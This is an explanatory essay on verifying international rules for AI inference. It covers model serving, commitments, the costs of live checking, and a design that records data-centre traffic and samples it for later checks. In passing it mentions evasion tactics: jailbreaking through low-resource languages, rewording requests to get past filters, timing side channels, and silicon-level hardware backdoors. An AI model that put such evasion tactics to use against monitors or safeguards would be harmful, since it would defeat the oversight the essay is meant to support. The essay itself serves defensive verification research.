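# Checking AI inference rules while models run: technical limits and the case for checking afterwards

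## What an inference rule is, and when it can be checked

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs. It is separate from training, the earlier process that creates the model. A chatbot produces every answer by inference, usually in a data centre far from the user. Inference rules are limits on which models may run, how much, for whom and on what subjects. States or regulators may one day agree on such rules.

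Rivals are unlikely to agree to rules of this kind unless each can check whether the other keeps them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined which AI agreements would allow this. They concluded that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that a few years of serious effort could change this. However, they also raised the possibility that checking inference rules while a model is still answering will not work at scale. To judge that, one needs some idea of how a data centre runs a model.

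### How a data centre serves a model

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same during inference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to its developer's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses only 49 billion of them to produce any one piece of text, because it sends each piece through a few of its many sub-networks ("experts").

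Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass runs the computation once through all the model's layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that nearly every token in an answer requires a separate pass, so a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand passes, one after another. The user's prompt is faster to process because the machine can handle all of its tokens together. The machine keeps the intermediate results in memory so that later passes need not repeat the work.

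For each pass, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single user. Serving one request at a time therefore wastes the chip's capacity, as *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating such systems, points out. Operators can instead batch requests from different users, so that the weights are read once for all of them. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that one type of Google chip reaches full efficiency only when about 240 requests generate text together, a number that varies with the hardware and is hard to reach in practice. The batch also changes many times a second, as new requests join and finished ones leave between one token and the next. According to *CoRun* (2026), the number of requests, their lengths and their places in the batch can all differ at every step.

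Large models also do not fit on one chip. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill 1.6 terabytes, and the chips used to run it in LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) hold 141 gigabytes each. *ConfluxServe* (2026) describes two of the ways operators split a model across chips. They can slice the weights so that each chip holds part of every layer, or they can give each group of chips a consecutive block of layers and pass the work from group to group. LMSYS used 16 chips for a layout that favoured quick answers and 32 for one that favoured volume. In one test of the larger layout, each chip handled 32 requests at once and produced about 703 tokens a second. The whole group therefore handled 1,024 requests at once and produced about 22,500 tokens a second, or about 22 a second for each user.

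No chip in the larger group holds the entire model. Harack and colleagues conclude that a mechanism on a single chip may have too little information to decide whether a rule applies, so enforcement will most likely have to work on a pod, a set of dozens to hundreds of chips that share a task. A data centre contains many pods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring equipment designed for sites of around 100,000 AI chips or more. As a crude indication of what "at scale" means, a site of that size would produce roughly 70 million tokens a second if every chip kept up the rate from the LMSYS test.

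### Prover and Verifier

In verification research, the Prover is the party that runs the models and must show that it follows the rules. The Verifier checks this without taking the Prover's word for it. Under a treaty between two states, each may well have both roles, proving its own compliance while checking the other's.

The Verifier has to plan for a Prover that cheats, mainly because of the incentives states face. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a state which restrains itself alone may fall behind its rivals, so states may refuse any limit they cannot see others keeping. A check that catches only careless violators would not reassure them, so Baker and colleagues look for methods that work even against states determined to hide what they do. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working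 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers the extreme case, in which the Prover is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and has the best hackers in the world.

Assuming that even this Prover wants to keep its cheating secret makes the Verifier's job easier. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, for whom cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If the harm to a state from exposure would be fifty times its expected gain, a detection chance of just over 2 per cent is enough to deter it. The Verifier can then leave most violations unstopped, provided the Prover cannot count on any particular one staying hidden.

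The Prover also distrusts the Verifier, which might want the Prover's weights, its code or its customers' conversations. Cankaya assumes that it does. This rules out the simplest solution, in which the Verifier's inspectors read everything that passes through the data centre. Both sides need a check that lets the Verifier learn whether the Prover kept the rules and almost nothing else.

### Four kinds of rule

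The rules that appear as examples in this literature fall into four kinds, and they differ in what a checker would have to know.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only models that have passed agreed tests may run | Which weights are on the chips |
| Quantity | No customer may use more than a set amount of computation | A complete count for each customer |
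| Content | No help with making biological or chemical weapons | The meaning of the prompt and the answer |
| User or purpose | Only vetted defenders may use a model to hunt for software flaws | Who is asking, and what for |

An identity rule links the model being run to what was done with it earlier, such as testing. In an example from Baker and colleagues, states require that a new model be tested for how much it would ease access to weapons of mass destruction before its developer may deploy it widely. Those tests protect nobody if the developer then runs a different model. Cankaya would extend the list of approved models to include those that a company runs only for its own staff.

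The quantity rule in Harack and colleagues caps "test-time compute", the extra computation a model can use on a problem, which tends to improve its answers. The cap therefore also limits the model's ability to some degree. Because the cap applies to each customer, the Prover must show that it can tell customers apart as well as count tokens. The total will also be wrong if even one batch of work goes unrecorded.

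Some content rules are much harder to check than others. Harack and colleagues mention a requirement that a model operate in only one language, because attackers sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language with little training data. Software can recognise a language quickly and with few mistakes. Harack and colleagues also mention a ban on topics connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is harder to check because two specialists might disagree about whether a page of chemistry amounts to help with a weapon.

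When a rule restricts users or purposes, the text of a request and its answer may not show whether the rule was broken. A security engineer and a criminal can send the same request to find a flaw in the same program and receive the same answer, and Harack and colleagues observe that the model cannot tell them apart. The relevant facts are outside the computation, in account records or contracts. Cankaya argues that the hardest violation to detect is an approved model put to a forbidden use, and that a system able to catch it would also catch unapproved models. The argument is plausible for forbidden content, but it needs something more for forbidden users, because rerunning the criminal's request would give an ordinary result.

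Real agreements could mix all four. Harack and colleagues imagine rules that depend at once on a data centre's location, its hardware, the user's identity and the computation used per minute.

### Plans, transcripts and commitments

To check the Prover's conduct against a rule, the Verifier needs a statement of what the Prover intends to do and a record of what it did.

The Prover declares the inference plan in advance. A full plan identifies the model by a fingerprint (a short code computed from its weights), lists the hardware, and states the permitted topics, the limits on tokens, memory and computation, and the treatment of each category of user. It must be exact enough for software to test actual requests against it, so a promise to use the model responsibly would not qualify. A partial plan can still be useful, since a simple identity rule may require only the fingerprint and the chips'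 serial numbers.

The inference transcript records one interaction. At minimum, it contains the model's fingerprint, the input and output tokens, and accompanying data such as the settings. Harack and colleagues expect that a Verifier with the plan, the transcript and enough computing power could establish that the transcript is correct and complete. One way is recomputation, running the recorded request again with the same settings and comparing the results, although exact repetition takes some engineering.

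The Prover can edit a transcript kept in its own files. A commitment guards against this. It is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record without revealing it, and it is usually made with a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. The hash function SHA-256 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the whole string, which then begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 string.

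Suppose the Prover serves a request in March, hashes the transcript and sends the Verifier only the 64-character hash. In June the Verifier asks for the record. The Prover produces it inside a facility that both sides trust, and a computer there hashes it again. If the Prover has changed even one word since March, the two hashes will not match. (When a record is short enough to guess, the Prover mixes in a secret random number before hashing, so that the Verifier can't find the record by hashing guesses.) *Sable* (2026), a proposal for proving cryptographically that a model produced a given answer, uses SHA-256 in much this way to tie one inference to particular weights, prompt and settings.

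Cryptographers call a commitment binding if its maker cannot later open it to different content. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) relies on a binding commitment to a whole list of values. The Prover commits to the list with one string and later opens a single entry, with a short proof that it was at that position in the list, while keeping the others secret. A Prover could similarly commit to a day's transcripts with one string, and the Verifier could ask to see a single transcript, such as number 48,211.

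A commitment cannot make a record true. A Prover that writes a false transcript in March and hashes it at once will pass the comparison in June. The value of a commitment therefore depends largely on who or what computes the hash, and from which data. Harack and colleagues consider two sources for the hash, security features inside the AI chips and separate hardware on the network. Cankaya and colleagues develop the network option, with devices that hash all the traffic on the wires into and out of the data centre.

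### The timing of a check

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments that people usually group together as "monitoring": when the Prover applies the rule, when it gives the Verifier a commitment about what it did, when the Verifier becomes able to check the claim, and, if the check finds a violation, when enforcement follows.

For example, a rule might ban help with nerve agents. A filter on the Prover's machines applies the rule by blocking a forbidden request within a second, and a hash of the exchange reaches the Verifier a moment later. The Verifier may open the record after three weeks, and a penalty might take months more. The filter belongs to the Prover, which could cheat by switching it off for a favoured customer. A live filter is therefore not enough for live verification, which also requires that the Verifier can know at the time that the filter is running and that nothing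 bypasses it.

The gaps between these moments can come from technical limits or political choice. The Verifier generally wants them short, since a violation can continue until someone notices it. The Prover often prefers them long, because older secrets are less dangerous to expose. But the Prover can also have reasons to want short gaps. Harack and colleagues suggest that quick rounds of checking make cooperation more stable for both parties.

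The check can happen at any of three points. Before inference starts, the Verifier can examine the plan and the hardware, but there are no prompts or answers to look at yet. The agreement might keep the chips locked until the plan has passed. During inference (in-flight verification), checking software can run beside the model. It can read intermediate results that are probably too bulky or too sensitive to keep, and it can hold back an answer before the user receives it. After inference (after-the-fact verification), the Verifier works from the transcript with no time limit, so it can run thorough tests and even rerun a full copy of the model.

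A live check depends on earlier ones. The checking software runs on the Prover's machines, so the Verifier needs evidence that it is present and unaltered. Harack and colleagues expect that evidence to come from the same sort of hardware mechanisms that support a check beforehand. One such mechanism is attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the software loaded on it.

The paper mentions live checking while discussing these time gaps, as an example of how a technical limit might force a delay. It says that technical limitations "may mean that in-flight verification of inference rules is infeasible at scale". It gives no measurement there, and refers instead to a later passage on the speed of inference and the burden of checking it. That passage leaves the matter open and includes live checking among the options, which "might be limited to two". One is to check each inference on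 the production hardware as it runs, which would cause some slowdown and put the Verifier's secret tests on the Prover's machines. The other is to save the data and examine it elsewhere.

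## Why live checking is hard at scale

Harack and colleagues list four things that any scheme for checking inference must balance: the Prover's secret data, the Verifier's secret tests, the computing overhead of the checks, and the delay between an inference and its check. Live checking almost eliminates the delay. The case against it is that the other three then become much harder to manage, and easing one tends to make another worse. If a check slows the model down, the operator can run the check on other machines, but then the data has to be sent there and somebody has to trust those machines with it.

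Checking only a small share of the traffic may not be enough either. Harack and colleagues point out that even modest use might help someone make a biological or cyber weapon, so a rule meant to prevent this could require closely checking a large proportion of all inferences. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at a thousand tokens per answer, produces a billion answers a day.

### The time budget

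Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second for one user, or one every 20 milliseconds. If a checker handles one token at a time and must approve each before the user sees it, it must finish each check within that time or the answer slows down.

The checker can take longer on each token if it works on several in parallel. If it checks five at once, each check can take 100 milliseconds, and the whole answer reaches the user a tenth of a second late, which hardly anyone would notice. The Prover then needs more hardware instead of more time. In the larger LMSYS test, 32 chips produced about 22,500 tokens a second, so a checker that handled them one at a time would have 44 microseconds for each. It would also have to keep track of 1,024 conversations at once, since each user in that test received only about 22 tokens a second. If the checker is itself a language model, checking a large service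 live requires running a second large service.

A checker cannot make some judgements token by token. It may have to read the last paragraph of a page of chemistry to tell whether the page helps with a weapon. To stop such an answer from reaching the user, the operator has to hold all of it back until the model has finished. A thousand tokens take 20 seconds to write, so the user waits 20 seconds, plus the time for the check, before reading anything. The operator could release the text in passages of 100 tokens, which cuts the initial wait to about two seconds. But the checker must then judge each passage without seeing what follows, and if it finds a violation in the eighth passage, the user already has the first seven.

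Delays also add up for AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and each step waits for the one before. If an agent takes 300 steps and a check adds two seconds to each, the task takes ten minutes longer. (A check on hidden reasoning is easier to fit in, because the user is waiting for the model to finish thinking anyway.)

Cost also limits live checking. Cankaya expects states and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Rerunning an answer takes roughly as much computation as producing it, so a 10 per cent budget would cover rerunning about one answer in ten, and a 1 per cent budget about one in a hundred. To examine every answer on the smaller budget, the Verifier would need a test that uses about a hundredth of the model's computation. That probably means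 a much smaller model or a simple rule, either of which is likely to miss violations. The operator and the Verifier therefore have to choose between a slower or more expensive service and a less thorough check.

Stronger guarantees make the choice worse. According to Harack and colleagues, most existing techniques for verifying that an inference ran correctly are many times slower than the inference itself, although researchers have begun to speed some of them up. Harack and colleagues also discuss live checks on training, and conclude that these would have to use few resources, run quickly and probably be fully automatic because they would run so often. A training run can last for months, but a model produces an answer in seconds, which leaves no time for human review.

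A later check uses as much computation as a live one, but it can run whenever machines are free. The Verifier can also pick which answers to examine after the Prover has committed to all of them. If the Verifier picks them live, the Prover's serving software may be able to detect which requests are being examined in time to follow the rules for them.

The time budget alone does not rule out live checking. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer software that inspects a model's output while the model runs and can flag or block forbidden content. Fast automatic judgement of text is therefore an ordinary commercial product. An operator can tolerate such a filter's errors in its own service, but a treaty partner would have to know how many errors the filter makes and that it was switched on.

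### The volume of internal state

Running the check on separate machines avoids slowing the model, but the data the check reads must be sent to those machines. Checking the model's internal state requires moving far more data than checking text.

A Verifier might want the internal state for two reasons. First, Harack and colleagues suggest that a live check could make sure a model is not reasoning in forbidden ways, and some of that reasoning may happen in internal numbers that never become text. Second, Cankaya adds that two slightly different computations can give the same output tokens, in which case only the intermediate results would distinguish them.

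As an illustration, take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model. For every token, each layer passes a list of 8,192 numbers to the next. At 2 bytes per number, one such list from every layer comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes for a single token. The token itself is only an entry in the model's vocabulary, and its number fits into 4 bytes. At a trillion tokens a day, the token numbers take up 4 terabytes and the internal state 1.3 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). With hard drives of 30 terabytes each, the tokens would fit on one drive. The internal state would fill about 44,000 drives every day.

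A trillion tokens a day is modest by current standards, about a sixth of what a site with 100,000 chips would produce at the rate in the LMSYS test. Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's API traffic, which comes from software built on its models, had grown by 40 per cent in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

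| Volume | Tokens a day | Token numbers, at 4 bytes each | Internal state, at 1.3 megabytes a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 1.3 exabytes |
| Google's API traffic, October 2026 (Rijo) | 46 trillion | 184 terabytes | 60 exabytes |
| All Google products, May 2026 (PC Gamer) | 105 trillion | 420 terabytes | 138 exabytes |

The last column applies the example model to Google's traffic. Google's own models surely have different dimensions, so the true figures could be several times larger or smaller. The example also omits the intermediate results each layer produces besides the list it passes on.

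Sending the data to a checker without storing it is easier, at least in theory. At the LMSYS rate of 703 tokens a second per chip, the example model would produce a little under a gigabyte of internal state per chip each second, which a modern data-centre network can carry. But the data is hard to collect. Cankaya notes that the links between the chips of a pod carry far more data than the links to the outside world, and that delays on the inner links hurt performance. Equipment that tapped the inner links would be expensive, and equipment that also removed hidden messages from the traffic would slow the model. The data on those links is also of little use without a record of which tokens the chips were processing. Cankaya's design therefore puts its network taps on the outer links, which carry the prompts and answers.

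The Verifier could ask for the internal state of only one of the 80 layers, but that would still come to about 16 petabytes (16,000 terabytes) a day, some 4,000 times the size of the token record. Cankaya suggests keeping only hashes or projections of the internal state (a projection is a short list of numbers calculated from a much longer one). These would be harder to fake if the Prover had to calculate them during the run, using a random value the Verifier had just supplied. The summaries are small enough to check later, but someone has to make them while the full state still exists.

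Some evidence is therefore available only during the run. A Verifier with the tokens, weights and settings can rerun the model later, but this only reproduces the internal state that the declared model should have had. The numbers that were actually on the Prover's chips are no longer available. If those chips did something else and still produced the recorded tokens, a summary taken during the run may be the only trace of it.

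The volume of internal state is also a reason to check live, because the state is hard to store or examine elsewhere, while a test on the chip itself can read the numbers and discard them. The simplest such test multiplies one layer's 8,192 numbers by 8,192 fixed weights and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations. The example model needs roughly 140 billion operations per token. Ansari describes a research method called LatentAudit that monitors a model's internal state in real time, though none of the four providers offers customers anything similar. Such a test could be fast and need little computation, but it would have to run on the Prover's machines.

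### Secret tests and secret data

Verifiers have good reason to hide their tests. If the Prover gets a copy of a program the Verifier uses to flag requests about nerve agents, it can privately try thousands of rewordings until one passes, then use only that one. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep at least part of their tests secret from developers and from each other.

The Prover's information is just as sensitive. An inference may contain a customer's medical history or an army's plans, and Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might have to cover intelligence agencies and militaries too. They rank this sensitivity among the main reasons why rules on using models are harder to verify than rules on training, which can often be checked with less private information. Ansari argues that monitoring users' individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance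 than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

If a live check runs on the production hardware, the Verifier's tests have to be there too. If it runs on the Verifier's hardware, the Prover's data has to be sent there immediately, in a form the test can process. The two states could instead build a neutral facility that receives the data and the tests and releases only the verdicts. Such a facility is central to most proposals for after-the-fact checks, but it is less suited to live checks because it would normally have no ordinary network connection to the outside. Harack and colleagues worry that the resulting delays could let violations continue for some time before the Verifier noticed.

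A live checking system would also be hard to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that both sides would have to trust every company in the chip supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, since any of them could have introduced a vulnerability. Open-source processors are easier to inspect but far slower than the best AI chips. The paper says that several layers of standard security might be good enough even with insecure chips, but that building the system could take years of collaboration. Cankaya is more pessimistic about shared chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. This adds no components and is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would therefore have each side bring computers it trusts, run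 the same check on both sets, and release a result only if the two sets agree.

Keeping secrets also adds delay. A dishonest Verifier could build its device to leak secrets through the timing of its messages, for instance by answering slightly early for a one and slightly late for a zero. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes that the Prover's equipment forward the messages in batches or at random moments. Live checking leaves little room for such delays, because the user can't receive an answer until the verdict arrives. The device could also leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, so Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. A device that checks a billion answers a day live has a billion chances to leak a bit this way. Checking a thousandth of them afterwards would reduce that to a million, and the results could be delayed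 because no user would be waiting for them.

A device that judged the meaning of requests live would also need large, changeable software, which would give an attacker many more ways in. The network taps in Cankaya's design are meant to be hard to attack because they do so little. Their fixed circuits capture and hash all traffic at full speed, without detecting where one request ends and the next begins. Cankaya therefore leaves the judging to a programmable system inside the Prover's facility, which reconstructs and checks a sample of the traffic afterwards.

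Confidential computing might solve this problem. In principle, it can run the Verifier's secret tests on the Prover's secret data inside a protected part of the chip, where neither side can read the other's secrets. The strength of the secrecy argument depends largely on whether two hostile states could trust that protection.

### Existing tools against a hostile operator

Many tools for controlling inference are already in use, and most of them work live. In September 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, set out to determine how ready these tools are and whom they would stop. Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms. Six monitor what a service does, for example by counting tokens. Seven are meant to verify reports about the service, and seven restrict it, for example by filtering outputs or limiting how fast a customer can send requests.

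Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale, based on published research and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon. A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a product, whether or not a regulator could rely on the result.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts, output filters, rate limits |
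| Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | 2 | Attestation that a model ran in protected hardware |
| Requires research, about 5 to 10 years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request as a tool of oversight |

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. A standard measure of agreement was 0.74 (1 would be perfect), but a version that counts near misses as disagreements was 0.53. Seven is also a small sample, so the ratings are best read as one informed person's judgement that has been partly checked.

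Ansari then assessed how well each mechanism would hold up against developers, deployers (who run the service), users, and people who retrain a finished model, each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, which is the Prover that a treaty has to worry about, Ansari rated 17 inadequate and three partial.

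Most of these checks fail because a state can host the model itself and leave out the filters, token counts and customer checks that an honest provider would run. Attestation and the cryptographic signing of an agent's actions are somewhat more robust, since the deployer can't easily forge a signature, but a state might get hold of the signing keys or compromise the attestation system. Rate limits received the third partial rating, on the grounds that a deployer still has to go through a commercial platform to reach a large market, but that seems generous when a state wants the model for its own use.

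The result supports the case against live checking, but less strongly than the headline number suggests. Ansari rated the mechanisms mostly as vendors sell them today or could soon sell them. Zero-knowledge proofs, for instance, were rated "inadequate" against a state because no vendor offers them, and the taxonomy has no entry for network taps that two governments have installed and inspected together. Ansari also based some of the failing ratings on the assumption that the state runs its models outside the monitored platform, whereas a treaty could require monitoring equipment at every declared site. Ansari does establish that the live controls already on the market would not satisfy a Verifier who distrusts the operator. Adding more of them would not help much, because most depend on the same operator being honest.

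### Simple facts are cheaper to check

Other researchers want faster compliance checks. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI systems change too quickly for human auditors, and that software will have to test them against the law continuously and with little delay. They warn that information even a fraction of a second old makes a wrong verdict more likely.

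Marino and Lane's argument is strong for an operator trying to keep a changing system within laws such as the EU's AI Act, because an audit may no longer apply once the operator has updated the model. But a past inference does not change, so a verdict on it is just as true if it comes months later. Marino and Lane also recognise that their software would depend on information from untrusted sources, and that verifying such information without direct access is an open problem. A Verifier facing a hostile state would have to solve that problem before the speed of checking mattered.

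The case against live checking is even weaker when the rule concerns a simple fact. To check that only approved models run, for example, the Verifier can compare a fingerprint of the weights with a list of approved fingerprints once, when the chips load the model, rather than for every token. In a week, the 32 chips in the LMSYS test would produce about 13.6 billion tokens from one loading of the weights. Spread over those tokens, a check that took several minutes would add almost no time to each, although the Verifier would still need some assurance that nobody had swapped the weights in the meantime. The list of approved models doesn't need to be secret, and the comparison reveals nothing about any customer's conversation. Harack and colleagues also consider attestation fast enough to use at scale today, unlike the slower kinds of proof.

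Limits on quantity are similar. Counting a token takes one addition, and all four providers in Ansari's survey already return a count with every answer. Checking a one-language rule takes a little more work, but the software is small and public, so using it reveals no secret test.

In each of these cases, a live check is fast, handles little data and can use a test that the Prover is allowed to read. But it still depends on the Prover's machines, which could report the wrong fingerprint or leave a batch of work out of the count.

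## The case for recording now and checking later

A live check has to collect evidence and evaluate it within the same few milliseconds. The alternative is to do these separately. Equipment in the data centre records everything while the models run, which has to be fast but requires no evaluation, and the Verifier examines a sample of the records days or months later. The fullest design of this kind is Cankaya's system overview of June 2026, a working draft released to attract corrections from engineers and policy experts, so parts of it may change. Cankaya and colleagues had outlined the same basic sequence in April, in their paper on fingerprinting a data centre's traffic.

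Recording everything is affordable because the record is mostly text, not internal state. In the earlier example of a trillion tokens a day, a year's tokens would fit on 49 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Real network traffic also contains formatting, file transfers and the operator's own commands. Even if these made the record a hundred times larger, a year would fill about 4,900 drives, far fewer than one day of internal state would need.

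### One request, from capture to verdict

Suppose a treaty allows only approved models, and someone sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre. In Cankaya's design, the following happens:

1. The question enters a pod and the answer leaves it over the same cable. A network tap on the cable hashes everything that passes.
2. The hashes travel down a fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same ones. The Prover calculates them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap has sent nothing else.
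3. The Prover keeps the readable traffic in its own building. It also writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.
4. Some weeks later, the Verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice to the trusted verification cluster, a small, isolated group of computers.
5. The Prover gives the cluster the traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings needed for a rerun. The cluster hashes the traffic again and compares the results with the Verifier's hashes.
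6. The cluster runs the declared model on the recorded question and compares the result with the recorded answer.
7. Software checks whether the model was on the approved list. If the treaty also restricts content, it checks the text too.
8. If all the computers in the cluster agree, a verdict goes to both sides.

The verdict contains very little information. If the records are in order, it might only repeat the hashes the Verifier picked. Otherwise, it could list the hashes of the suspicious records. In either case, the Verifier doesn't learn what the user asked.

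The manifest helps the Verifier choose traffic more efficiently. Without it, the Verifier would have to pick long stretches of traffic, hoping they contained whole requests. If the Prover shares a version of the manifest with simple labels, the Verifier can choose among the answers and ignore the file downloads. The Prover might label something falsely, but the cluster compares the labels with the traffic it opens.

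The rerun is what exposes a false record, which would pass the comparison in step 5. If the Prover used a forbidden model and declared an approved one, the cluster will probably get a different text when it runs the approved model on the same question with the same settings. The settings have to be exact for this to work. They include the type of chip, the software versions, the way the operator split the model across chips and the size of the batch at each pass. Only the batch size changes while the service is running, so Cankaya argues that logging it, one whole number per pass, is enough. (Honest reruns can still differ slightly if the cluster does the arithmetic in another order, so it needs a way to tell such differences from cheating.)

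A failed check can mean different things. If the Prover cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match its hash, the Prover has failed outright. Without that rule, it could claim to have lost incriminating traffic. If the rerun gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied about the model or the settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the cluster disagree, the cluster releases no verdict and the two sides investigate.

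Cankaya does not specify how they would investigate, which is a serious gap. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit and cause a mismatch. If the Verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if a state can blame any mismatch on a fault, it has less reason to fear the checks. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a procedure that ends by attributing each mismatch to error or malice.

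Besides allowing more time, checking later lets the Verifier recheck the records with better software for as long as the Prover has to keep them. A later filter might catch a forbidden request that someone worded to get past this year's filter.

### Choosing after the commitment

The Verifier must not reveal which requests it will check until it has the hashes. If the Prover knew before serving the requests, it could follow the rules for the ones to be checked and break them for others. If it found out afterwards but before sending the hashes, which commit it to its records, it could still falsify the records of any chosen request that broke the rules.

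By the time the Verifier has the hashes, the Prover has already recorded each of the thousand violations either truthfully, in which case the screening software may recognise it, or falsely, in which case the rerun should fail. The Prover can then only hope that the Verifier picks other records. The Verifier's choice must also be unpredictable, because a Prover that could guess which records would be checked would have the same advantage as one that knew.

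### How many records to check

Let *f* be the share of requests that break the rules and *n* the number of records that the Verifier checks. One record picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 0.1 per cent of requests violate the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 10 per cent with 100 random samples, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 95 per cent with 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/*f* samples, where *f* is the fraction of requests that violate the rules.

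The formula does not depend on the total number of requests, so a Verifier needs the same 3,000 samples whether the data centre serves ten million requests or ten billion. This is why Cankaya expects even a few hundred to a few thousand checks per audit to be useful. The next table applies the formula to a service that gives a billion answers a day.

| Share of answers that violate | Violating answers a day | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of all answers checked |
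|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 300 | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 3,000 | 0.0003% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million | 0.3% |
| A single answer | 1 | 950 million | 95% |

(The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. The last row doesn't need it, because the chance of picking one particular answer is simply the share of answers checked.)

The second column shows the weakness of sampling. At this service, a violation rate of 0.1 per cent means a million forbidden answers a day. That may be tolerable if the rule limits how much computation each customer can use. But if the rule is meant to keep nerve-agent recipes from terrorists, a single answer may be too many, and a Verifier that checks 3 million records a day would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

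Repeated violations are much riskier for the Prover. At the same sampling rate, a Prover that cheats once a day for a year faces a 67 per cent chance of discovery (1 − 0.997^365). Seven forbidden answers raise the chance to just above 2 per cent, the level that deterred the state in the earlier example. Sampling should therefore deter a state from breaking the rules regularly, but it will not deter one that needs a single answer badly enough to accept a 0.3 per cent risk.

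The formula also assumes that checks catch every violation in the sample. If the screening software misses half of them, the Verifier needs twice as many samples. Checks can also raise false alarms. If one honest record in a million fails its check because of a fault, a Verifier checking 3 million samples a day would see about three false alarms a day. If one answer in a million also violated the rules, the Verifier would see about as many real violations, and a state that had cheated could plausibly blame its equipment.

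### Rerunning a finished text

Rerunning an answer can be faster and cheaper than writing it. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but the record already contains every token, so the cluster can feed the question and answer into the model together, as it would a long prompt. A single pass gives the model's probabilities at every position. The cluster then checks whether the model would have produced each recorded token at that point with the declared settings.

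Rerunning an answer to check it takes about as much arithmetic as writing it did, but the chips read the weights from memory once for the whole answer instead of once for every token. This saves less for a busy operator than for one serving a single user at a time, because batching already spreads each reading across many users. The rerun is also much faster. An answer that took 20 seconds to write may take under a second to check.

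A live checker can process tokens in parallel only once the model has written them. Checking afterwards still requires a record of the complete text, including any hidden reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Otherwise the cluster would have to generate the missing part again, one token at a time.

Cankaya points to a method called DiFR that reruns answers efficiently in "prefill", the mode in which a model processes a prompt. This parallel pass may add numbers in a different order from the original run and get slightly different results, so DiFR compares the rerun with the record statistically. Cankaya has also written software that reproduces the original order of the arithmetic exactly, but it is a proof of concept and not yet built for speed.

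Sampling keeps the amount of repeated computation small even without the saving from parallel processing. Checking 3 million answers out of a billion means repeating 0.3 per cent of the work, or 0.9 per cent if three separate sets of computers each repeat it, as Cankaya proposes. This is just under the 1 per cent that Cankaya considers ideal for the whole system, although the taps, the guards and the building would cost extra. The Verifier could also rerun single passes instead of whole answers, which would give it more samples for the same amount of computation.

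### The trusted verification cluster

The cluster is the one place where the Verifier's computers handle the Prover's readable records, so it needs the strictest security. Cankaya would put it inside the Prover's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. It would contain at least three sets of computers. The Prover trusts one set, the Verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last, so nobody controls the whole cluster. Each set runs the whole check independently on the same data. The cluster might fit into three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than an entire data centre.

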